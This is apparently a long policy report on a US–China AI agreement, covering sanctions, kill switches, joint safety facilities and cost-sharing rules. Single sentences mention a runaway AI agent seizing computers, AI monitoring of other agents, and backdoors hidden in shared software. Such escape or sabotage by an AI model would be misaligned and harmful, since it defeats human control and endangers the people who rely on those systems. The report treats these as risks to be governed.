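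- **Enrichment:** no more than 3.67 percent of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, for 15 years. Weapons usually need about 90 percent.
- **Stockpile:** no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, also for 15 years. Iran sent about 11 tonnes abroad to comply.
- **Centrifuges:** no more than 5,060 enriching uranium, for ten years.

Together these limits meant that Iran would need about a year, rather than two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb. In the model's terms, they raised the chance of stopping a breach in time. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could visit the enrichment plants daily, and a dispute over access to any other site had to end within 24 days.

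The inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the limits on uranium. Iran twice exceeded a separate limit of 130 tonnes on heavy water, which some reactors use. Both times the excess was less than a tonne, and Iran sent it abroad. Up to this point, the parties were treating small breaches much as Chayes and Chayes advise.

In May 2018, President Trump withdrew from the deal, arguing that its limits expired too soon and did not cover missiles. The United States then restored its sanctions on Iran, which was complying. The United States could leave easily because the deal was a political commitment, although a Security Council resolution had endorsed it. Iran waited a year for European governments to make up for the lost trade and then exceeded the limits openly and in steps. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

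Iran had accepted the limits in return for sanctions relief, and once most of that relief was gone, it had little left to lose by breaking them. The deal set a penalty for Iran but none for the United States. Neither unclear wording nor incapacity explains these breaches.

The penalty for Iran was "snapback". If a participant in the deal reported serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote but could not veto the return of sanctions. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later as designed, although Russia and China called the move invalid. By then Iran had been over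 the limits for six years, and Israel and the United States had already bombed its nuclear sites, so the sanctions came too late to restore the limits.

China would have reason to fear that a future American president might leave an AI agreement as Trump left this one. An act of Congress would make that harder. The two countries could also exchange benefits in small steps, so that neither gives up much before the other has done its part.

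### Sanctions and chip denial

The simplest penalty for an AI breach would be to cut off the supply of chips, which would also slow the next breach. China would have much to lose. The Hudson Institute says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

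The threat is weaker than these figures suggest, because China has shown it will give up American chips to build its own industry. The South China Morning Post reported that Beijing effectively banned Nvidia's H20 and kept out the more powerful H200 after Washington allowed its sale. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China's plans for its own supply chain long predate the American restrictions. But GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* cites continued smuggling as evidence that Chinese companies still depend on American chips.

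A penalty also deters only if it is not already in force. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, and Amodei's plan would keep doing so during a slowdown. Controls that apply whether or not China complies give it no reason to comply. To turn them into an incentive, Washington would have to relax some of them when China joined and restore them after a breach. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes this as a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls. An AI agreement would need some of both, because China would not comply in exchange for chips that it could easily smuggle.

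Broader trade sanctions would hurt more, but China can retaliate. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan of Brookings mentions Chinese controls on rare earths and notes that American data centres depend on Chinese components. Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after China retaliated, according to GZERO Media. Chinese leaders might therefore expect Washington to back down again.

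### The stronger measures in the MIRI draft

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an executive council could respond to a breach by adding inspections, making the state give up chips or calling for sanctions. But the council must act by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself, or even a surprise inspection of its own sites. As with the snapback procedure and the WTO, the rule could be reversed, so that a breach reported by the agreement's technical body would stand unless both governments rejected the finding. A powerful state may still find a way around such a rule. Since 2019 the United States has disabled the WTO's appeals body by blocking new judges, so a government that loses a case can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

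If sanctions fail, the draft allows "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, whether or not they have joined. These include cyber-sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacking state must publish its reasons, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat has ended. The other parties promise not to treat the attack as aggression, and the council reviews it.

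Scher and colleagues want these measures written into the agreement because a clear threat deters better than a vague one. Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do, so each would doubt that the other would start a war over a training run. The threat is more believable against a weaker state outside the agreement.

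It would also be hard to justify in law. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Chayes and Chayes recall that during the Cuban missile crisis, lawyers at the US State Department argued that even the Soviet missiles did not amount to an armed attack. Parties could consent in advance to measures against themselves, but a state outside the agreement would not have consented.

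An automatic penalty would avoid the need to threaten war. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's large clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some form of kill switch. Such a switch could stop a breach within minutes, but a government could also use it in an unrelated crisis to cripple its rival's economy. The switch would be less dangerous if a shutdown expired after a few days unless a joint panel renewed it.

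The draft also makes leaving difficult. A state must give 12 months' notice and, before it goes, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The terms are this strict because North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later built weapons despite sanctions. But no one could easily make the United States or China disable its own data centres before withdrawing.

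### Would China accept second place?

All these penalties assume that China has joined. Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. Washington could make refusal less attractive by threatening to throttle trade in general or by focusing the threat on chips and computing power.

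Suppose continued racing is worth $50 billion to Sudland, and a deal that keeps it in second place is worth $30 billion. Sudland will refuse the deal. Norland could threaten measures that reduce the value of racing to $25 billion, which would make signing the better choice. But if retaliation would cost Norland $20 billion, and slowing Sudland is worth only $15 billion to Norland, Sudland will expect Norland not to carry out the threat. Norland could instead offer a better deal, such as a common ceiling that Sudland is allowed to reach. If that deal is worth $55 billion to Sudland, it has reason to sign without any threat and less reason to cheat later.

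Anyone who threatens a penalty must also say how to avoid it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. With a numeric threshold, China would at least know exactly what it had to do to avoid the penalty.

The United States would need China's agreement less if it could slow down alone and stay ahead. ChinaTalk argues that this is more realistic than many people think, because Chinese developers depend on following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and buy training materials later at lower prices. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have about six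 months less material to learn from.

How much of its lead America keeps depends on how much China also slows down. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind, and American companies work at half speed for a year, making six months' progress. The gap shrinks to one month if Chinese companies make 12 months' progress in that year, and to four months if they make nine. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies halted completely, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. This is compatible with ChinaTalk's estimate, which is for a slowdown or a delay in releases.

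ChinaTalk's argument supports a unilateral slowdown better than it supports a treaty. If a joint slowdown would preserve the American lead, China would reject it for that reason. The Center for American Progress holds that pacing requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. China's interest would have to come from something other than the race, such as access to chips, protection from accidents or the right to catch up.

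### States outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would leave other states free to exceed the threshold. Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so they want almost every state to join. Members would gain security and access to supervised computing, while outsiders would face sanctions and could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Payments could also persuade states to join.

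Trade restrictions should work at first, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, because a few producers control the supply. But the compute needed for a breach may keep falling, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that more states and groups could then exceed the threshold, which would make enforcement more expensive. If ten outside states each had a 1 percent chance of a successful breach every year, the chance that none succeeded in ten years would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived with India, Pakistan and Israel outside it, but Scher and colleagues think that even one breach leading to superintelligence would be too many.

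The drafts say little about how to keep computing power from outsiders. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include export controls on AI chips, and only one restricts outsiders' use of cloud computing. A state with no advanced chips could rent thousands in another country, as Chinese companies already do in South-East Asia. In November 2026 the United States issued a rule against overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. An AI agreement would need a similar rule in every country that rents out chips.

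## What safety infrastructure could states fund together?

Once a developer publishes a dangerous AI model's parameters, no facility can remove the danger the way a desalting plant takes salt out of river water before the next user needs it. Anyone can copy the parameters, run the model on their own computers and train away the safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this spread irreversible and puts openly downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Joint AI facilities therefore have to do most of their work before a model's release, since afterwards they can only limit the damage.

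States could share facilities for four purposes:

- **Prevention:** research into making models safe.
- **Detection:** centres that test models and watch for new dangers.
- **Response:** teams that deal with incidents and repair weak software.
- **Replacement:** access to approved models for countries that give up building their own.

### Safety research

In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero (2026) plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing centre in Canada. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system that should give evidence-based answers without goals of its own. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. The system should also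 be able to monitor other AI agents, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

The two governments did this without a treaty. Seven months earlier, their joint declaration of intent had mentioned LawZero only as a possible area of cooperation, according to *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026). Ministers from both countries justified the funding partly as a way to strengthen their technological sovereignty. That argument helps win domestic support, but a laboratory meant to strengthen its funders' sovereignty is unlikely to admit a rival state.

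The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund that spreads its money more widely. It pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists funders including public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as AI companies and charities. Canada's safety institute pledged C$1 million, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

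The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded 60 grants, averaging about £450,000 each. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives examples. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help keep AI systems under control, and researchers at Stanford are trying to make the results of training easier to predict. It is too early to judge what the grants have achieved.

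AISI promised a second round for summer 2026. Applications are now closed, and it considers a similar programme unlikely this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A voluntary fund can start quickly, but researchers cannot count on it to continue.

### A "CERN for AI"

"Middle powers", the countries that cannot match American or Chinese computing capacity, could combine their research institutes and computing budgets and split the cost of training models with built-in safety guarantees. Nicolas Miailhe of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect suggests this in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. He compares it to CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries share particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Miailhe thinks pooling resources would also give these countries a role in verifying other countries' compliance.

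Such a laboratory would struggle to match the largest American models. By Miailhe's figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Even if the EU gave the laboratory all of its computing capacity, the United States would have about 15 times as much.

Some treaty drafts would instead make a joint laboratory the only place where anyone may train models above a threshold. Besides Tolga Bilge's draft, Scholefield and colleagues describe two such proposals. In Miotti and Wasil's, only a "Multinational AGI Consortium" could train models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use a judgement about risk instead of a FLOP count. Their laboratory would develop models whose risk is above a "tolerable" level, and nobody could build models with an "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls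 exist.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares proposals for a joint AI laboratory to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Those plans failed because the United States would not give up its bombs before controls were in place, and the Soviet Union would not accept controls before the bombs were given up. A joint AI laboratory could face the same problem, because American companies would have to stop their most valuable work before anyone knew whether the laboratory could replace it.

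Large joint projects can also be slow. The United States, Russia and China are all partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France that is nine years behind schedule. If AI training becomes three times as efficient each year, as assumed earlier, a given number of FLOP would achieve about 20,000 times as much after nine years (3^9 ≈ 19,700). A laboratory designed around today's training runs could therefore be obsolete by the time it opened.

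A smaller version that seems more practical is an international computing cluster for safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests one because some experiments need very large models that academics cannot afford to run. The partners could also test verification devices on it.

### Testing centres

The closest thing to a joint testing centre is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It links public institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Governments founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, then renamed it and narrowed its focus to measurement in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses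 on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The American member has also changed its name, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The network has carried out three joint tests. The first, a trial in November 2024, led to a larger exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes that second exercise. The third, in July 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes it. AISI's list of participants for the third exercise does not include the United States.

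These exercises improve testing methods but do not determine whether a model is safe enough to release. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance document in Seoul. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, get the best performance from a model and make their results comparable. Shared methods would matter a great deal if a treaty made test results legally important, because without them two governments could test the same model and reach different answers.

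Scholefield and colleagues want a network of this kind to have the power to pause development. The present network is far from having that power, and the science isn't ready either. They quote AISI's own view that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions correctly is different from helping a beginner make a weapon.

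Righetti would rather have tests that could persuade a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Such trials are expensive and need strict security, so governments have a good reason to fund them together.

A joint centre would also have to keep its test questions secret. CAISSI and the company Scale AI have produced 600 chemistry questions to measure how much models help with potentially dangerous work. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive explains that models learn from widely distributed tests, so a trustworthy test needs questions they have never seen. Norland would worry that Sudland's officials might pass the questions to Sudland's companies, so a third country could hold them. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10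 million in grants for work on how middle powers can help, including as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers.

### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations has set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which studies AI but does not test models. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a report each year. Minkara gives their term as February 2026 to February 2029. They published a preliminary report in July, when governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to UN News (2026), the panel's role is scientific rather than regulatory, so it cannot set a threshold or inspect a company.

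The UN's AI panel could still help governments revise a threshold, as the Montreal Protocol's expert panels did for ozone-destroying chemicals, but American opposition is an obstacle. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. China supports the panel but is not in the testing network, which includes the United States.

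### Incident teams and defensive security

Work on responding to accidents is less advanced. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents. They also want developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A month earlier, six large American technology companies had agreed to safety measures with the White House, but the accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thinks the AI Act already deals adequately with the risk from rogue systems.

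An incident centre could grow out of the channel the United States and China agreed to create in September. At first it might only keep a common definition of an incident and a list of people to call. Later it could employ specialists who help a country trace a runaway AI agent or shut down the computers the agent has taken over.

There is a precedent in computer security, where national and company response teams have exchanged warnings since 1990 through an association called FIRST. But FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A voluntary AI centre could lose members in the same way during a crisis, when it would be most useful for rivals to keep talking.

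States could also pay to repair weak software. In 2026, Casper and colleagues made "societal resilience" one of their four main research areas because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They report that new models increased the number of real-world flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. Their priorities include quicker repairs and worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to get the ingredients for a biological weapon.

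Norland and Sudland could jointly pay engineers to fix open-source programs that hospitals and power companies in both countries use. This work comes closest to a desalting plant, because it reduces the harm even if the dangerous model stays in circulation, and it protects a country no matter who released the model. The engineers would have to publish each repair soon after finding the flaw, since a secret list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to both countries' hackers.

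### Access to approved models

A country that accepts a training limit gives up models it might have built. A shared service could make up for part of that loss by running approved models for its hospitals, schools and companies. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, member states would be offered supervised computing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in February 2026 for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI, which would pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. That fund is for development rather than safety, but a treaty could include a similar one to attract members.

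Running a model takes much less computing than training one. A common rule of thumb is two FLOP per parameter for each token the model writes. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Chips are less efficient when they run models, so suppose a thousand H100s manage only a tenth of the 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second assumed for training:

4 × 10^16 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 200,000 tokens per second

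That is about 17 billion tokens a day, or 10,000 each for 1.7 million people. But the operators could use the same chips for training, so the service would need inspections like any other large cluster. It would also leave its users dependent on whoever controls the models, so China would probably not accept access as a substitute for building its own.

### Would shared research help a rival?

Many officials doubt that rivals should work together on AI at all. Bucknall and colleagues divide the danger into four risks:

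- Safety research could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help a rival more than it helps the leader.
- It could reveal military or commercial secrets.
- A partner could sabotage shared systems, for instance by hiding a backdoor in the software.

The first risk is real because some safety methods also make models more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models better behaved and also much better products. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer.

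The usual argument for sharing safety work is that every country gains when its rivals' AI is safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to spread solutions, even ones it developed alone. In the early 1960s, a Soviet nuclear accident would have endangered Americans too, and the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

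However, Bucknall and colleagues note that the early lock designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. Sharing methods for controlling an advanced AI model may require similar cooperation and trust, because engineers might have to discuss how they built the model.

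The reply also assumes that a safer method doesn't change how much a rival does. Suppose Sudland carries out one risky training run a year, with a 2 percent chance of a disaster that would also harm Norland. Norland shares a method that halves the danger of each run. The yearly risk then depends on what Sudland does next:

| Sudland's runs per year | Risk per run | Chance of at least one disaster |
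|---|---|---|
| 1, without the method | 2% | 2% |
| 1, with the method | 1% | 1% |
| 2, with the method | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3, with the method | 1% | 2.97% |

If fear of an accident was holding Sudland back, the safer method could lead it to train more and leave Norland in more danger than before. A binding threshold would make shared research safer by limiting how much Sudland could train in response.

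The risks also vary with the kind of work. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas and judge verification research and common protocols easier for rivals to share than infrastructure and testing methods.

| Area | Main risk | Safer form of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Inspectors learn about chips or site security, or a partner hides a backdoor | Develop the tools openly and pay outsiders to find faults |
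| Protocols and standards | Governments promote rules that favour their own companies | Write down practices that all sides already know |
| Infrastructure | A partner uses shared chips or software to build better models | Share software for running tests, and record all use of shared chips |
| Testing methods | Techniques that bring out a model's full abilities also improve it, and weapons tests reveal secrets | Test for false or biased answers, or work on making tests reliable |

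Verification research carries less risk because it is usually used to confirm claims, not to improve models. For example, a tool that measures how much compute a training run used does not help anyone build a better model. States could also fund shared standards for protecting a model's parameters from theft, as long as each company keeps its own security arrangements confidential.

The testing network was able to include cybersecurity, one of the harder areas, in its third exercise largely because many of its members are allies. Canada's institute still advises evaluators to withhold data on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers, along with methods for defeating a model's safeguards. If China joined, the members would probably have to return to safer subjects, such as how models behave in different languages.

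Researchers in rival countries already cooperate. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They agreed on research priorities. That is much easier than sharing a laboratory, but their agreement shows that the political obstacles are greater between governments than between scientists.

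### What needs a binding agreement?

Most of these facilities can begin as voluntary projects. A binding agreement becomes necessary when a facility needs powers over companies or has to keep working during a dispute.

| Facility | Can start without a treaty | Needs a binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Grants, a small shared cluster | Funding that members must continue for several years |
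| Testing centre | Common methods, trial exercises | A duty to submit models, and power to stop a release |
| Incident centre | Shared definitions, a voluntary registry | A duty to report, and access to the affected computers |
| Joint laboratory | Work on existing models | The exclusive right to train above a threshold |
| Access to models | Subsidised computing | A supply that a partner cannot cut off in an unrelated quarrel |

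Scher and colleagues recommend a similar order. Early in their plan, countries set up secure channels between officials and invest in prototype verification tools. They then make safety commitments and fund shared research infrastructure, and they turn this cooperation into a formal agreement only in the last stage. Barnett would also have countries exchange information about the locations of large data centres and the abilities of unreleased models. Governments could use this information to judge when a limit had become necessary.

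Miailhe cites the ozone treaties as a precedent for starting with voluntary cooperation. The Vienna Convention of 1985 covered research and data exchange but set no limits on chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. Scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole between the two treaties, so early cooperation was not the only reason the limits followed so quickly. An AI accident might create the same urgency, but it could also do irreversible harm.

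Verification research is the best place for the United States and China to begin. It is among the safest work to share, costs far less than a joint laboratory, and doesn't require either government to accept a limit first. The two countries would also need its results before they could trust a testing centre with power over their companies or a laboratory with a monopoly on large training runs.

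## How should the cost be divided?

If the United States and China build a shared AI facility, the formula they choose for dividing the cost could move more than $300 million of a $1 billion bill from one country to the other. An equal split with equal votes is probably the easiest for two rivals to accept. If many countries join, the scale the United Nations uses to divide its budget is a better starting point, because governments already use it. Charging each country by its computing capacity would give governments a reason to hide chips from the inspectors, even though it seems fair.

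### Six rules and their incentives

| Rule | Why it might be fair | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| The polluter pays | Whoever creates the danger should pay to reduce it | Less of the harmful activity, but also refusal to join |
| The beneficiary pays | Whoever gains the protection should pay for it | Participation by a reluctant polluter, but also delay |
| Equal shares | Equal partners have equal duties | Equal influence, though poor countries may stay out |
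| Ability to pay | Richer countries can spare the money more easily | Wide membership, with no incentive to reduce the danger |
| Share of the activity | Countries with more AI chips create more work for inspectors | Slightly less activity, and under-reporting |
| Charges for use | Whoever uses a service should pay for it | Less use, even when use makes everyone safer |

The Rhine states combined the first two rules, since both the polluters and the Netherlands paid.

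A state will join only if the facility is worth more to it than its share of the cost. Suppose an inspection centre costs $100 million a year and is worth $70 million to Norland and $40 million to Sudland. Under equal shares, Sudland would pay $50 million for something worth $40 million, so it would refuse. Both countries gain if Norland pays between $60 million and $70 million and Sudland pays the rest. But neither government knows how much the other values the centre, so each can lower its share by understating what the centre is worth to it. A standard formula leaves less room for such bargaining.

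Paying a polluter can also reward it for waiting. Suppose Sudland could protect its most dangerous models from theft today for $10 million. If it expects Norland to offer 60 percent of the cost next year, it can expect to save $6 million by waiting. It will wait unless it expects a year of poor security to cost it more than $6 million.

Payments can even increase the harm. Under the Kyoto Protocol's carbon market, the operators of some chemical plants earned so much for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate, that they had a reason to produce more of it. The European Union stopped accepting those credits in 2013. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by paying only for data centres that existed before the talks began, and by offering less money to states that join late.

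### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, pays developing countries to comply with the ozone treaty. According to the fund, the money goes towards closing factories that make ozone-destroying chemicals, converting others to safer chemicals, and training technicians and customs officers.

The treaty text, in Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, requires the Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying beyond what a factory would have spent anyway. Suppose a refrigerator maker needs new equipment for $3 million and would otherwise have spent $2 million on ordinary replacements. The safer chemical adds $200,000 in running costs and saves $100,000 in electricity. The incremental cost is then $1.1 million. The Fund also reduces its grants to foreign-owned factories. In 1995 it decided not to pay for converting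 any production capacity installed after July of that year, which removed the incentive to build a polluting factory in order to be paid to clean it up.

Developed countries pay according to the UN scale, which reflects ability to pay. Their UN rates add up to about 65 percent, so the Fund's treasurer raises them to total 100 percent, with a limit of 22 percent for any one country. The Ozone Secretariat's *Scale of assessments, rates of exchange and average inflation rates* (2026) gives the results for 2027 to 2029. The United States stays at 22 percent, while the scaling raises Japan's rate from 6.9 to 12.6 percent and Germany's from 5.7 to 10.4 percent. Without the limit, the United States would pay about 34 percent.

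China's UN rate is now 20 percent, but it is not on the list of payers because the treaty still treats it as a developing country. The treaty only encourages developing countries to contribute. An AI agreement that divided its members into permanent groups of payers and recipients could become outdated in the same way.

Negotiators also disagreed over whether the money had to be new. At an early meeting recorded by the Ozone Secretariat, one delegation wanted to use existing World Bank resources. The final text requires contributions to be additional to other aid, so donors cannot count money they were already giving.

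An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the spending. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, it assesses every project with incremental costs above $500,000, and a country can ask it to review a decision on a smaller one. Each member, including the largest donor, has one vote. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, the same rule used to adjust the treaty's limits. With all 14 voting, any four donors or any four recipients can block a proposal. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, this keeps either group from dominating the Fund.

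### How much the Fund has received and achieved

Every three years, the treaty's parties agree on a new budget, called a replenishment. The first was $160 million, and the next ten ranged from $450 million to $573 million. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. The 12 budgets add up to $6.2 billion, but this total counts some money twice, because the Fund carries unspent amounts into the next period.

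Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that about half of the record budget was carried over, mainly because the pandemic had delayed projects. That leaves about $480 million in new money, almost the same as the $475 million the IISD gives for the previous period.

In July 2026, the treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. Donors such as the United States and Japan wanted estimates based on the chemicals countries actually use, not the maximum the treaty allows them. New Zealand complained that overestimates leave large unspent balances. China and other recipients wanted the budget to match the needs the panel had identified. In November the parties settled on $695 million, of which $360 million is new and $335 million is carried over, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported.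 New contributions fell by about a quarter. The American share of 22 percent would be about $79 million of the new money over three years.

An expert estimate can therefore guide the negotiations without deciding them. Donors were also cautious because the Fund had spent more slowly than planned. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the United States argued in 2025 that the Fund's committee would probably approve little more than half of the previous budget. An AI agreement could avoid this argument by setting a smaller initial budget and promising more money once it is spent.

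Under the treaty, the world has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-destroying substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Fund is only partly responsible, since wealthy countries paid for their own reductions and trade restrictions pushed others to join. But its money removed one of the main reasons for developing countries to stay out. This arrangement works less well where governments cannot measure the problem. For example, atmospheric readings of HFC-23 still do not match the emissions that countries report.

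Incremental cost would be harder to define for AI. A government can show what it spends on a chip registry or on hosting inspectors, but not what it would have earned from a model it never trained, and any state could claim that such a model would have been worth billions. A fund of this kind should therefore cover compliance costs but not lost profits.

### How Europe pays for air-pollution monitoring

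The European programme EMEP monitors air pollution that crosses borders. The 1979 convention behind it had no rules on financing, so the programme depended on the UN Environment Programme and on voluntary payments. The preamble to its 1984 financing protocol, published by InforMEA, calls that money "inadequate" for the planned work. The protocol made contributions compulsory, but according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*, it took effect only in January 1988, more than three years after governments began signing it.

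Every party in the area that EMEP covers must pay each year. Parties elsewhere, such as the United States and Canada, can contribute voluntarily. Countries may pay in convertible currency, in other currency or in kind, under a rule reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1988). This helped communist countries, whose money was hard to exchange. China could similarly provide engineers or chips to an AI centre, if the partners agreed in advance what these were worth.

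The secretariat calculates the contributions from the budget and the UN scale, as the UNECE (2008) paper for the 2009 budget shows. In simplified form, the calculation is:

contribution = budget × country's UN rate ÷ sum of all the payers' UN rates

If the budget is $2 million and the paying countries' UN rates add up to 40 percent, a country with a rate of 4 percent pays $2 million × 4 ÷ 40 = $200,000. If a large country leaves, the sum of the rates falls and each remaining country pays more.

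A country's bill does not depend on how much pollution EMEP traces back to it. If it did, governments would have a reason to dispute the readings or move the monitors.

Making the payments compulsory did not ensure that parties paid them. Both the 2009 budget paper and UNECE's *Financial requirements for the implementation of the Convention* (2004) report unpaid contributions. Other treaties have had the same problem. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), from the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, does not list the United States among the states that had paid in full by 26 July. The Montreal Protocol's secretariat warned in July that the separate fund for its running costs could fall below the required reserve by 2031, and some delegates blamed unpaid contributions.

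EMEP can survive some arrears because it has dozens of contributors, but an American-Chinese centre would lose about half its income if one partner stopped paying. The UN's usual penalty is to take away a state's vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years of dues. That would be useless here, because a centre with two members cannot function if only one of them can vote. Having both countries pay a year in advance would be safer.

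### Splitting a $1 billion centre

Suppose the United States and China build a $1 billion testing centre. Under any rule based on shares, the American payment is:

$1 billion × American share ÷ (American share + Chinese share)

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the American rate at 22 percent and the Chinese rate at 20.004 percent for 2025 to 2027. If the two countries divided the cost in proportion to these rates, the United States would pay 22 ÷ 42.004, or about 52.4 percent. The scale starts from each country's national income, adjusts it for debt and low income per person, and caps rates at 22 percent.

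The shares of computing capacity given earlier, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, match an Epoch AI estimate of AI clusters in May 2025. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and domestic production, is that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

| Rule | United States pays | China pays |
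|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $500 million | $500 million |
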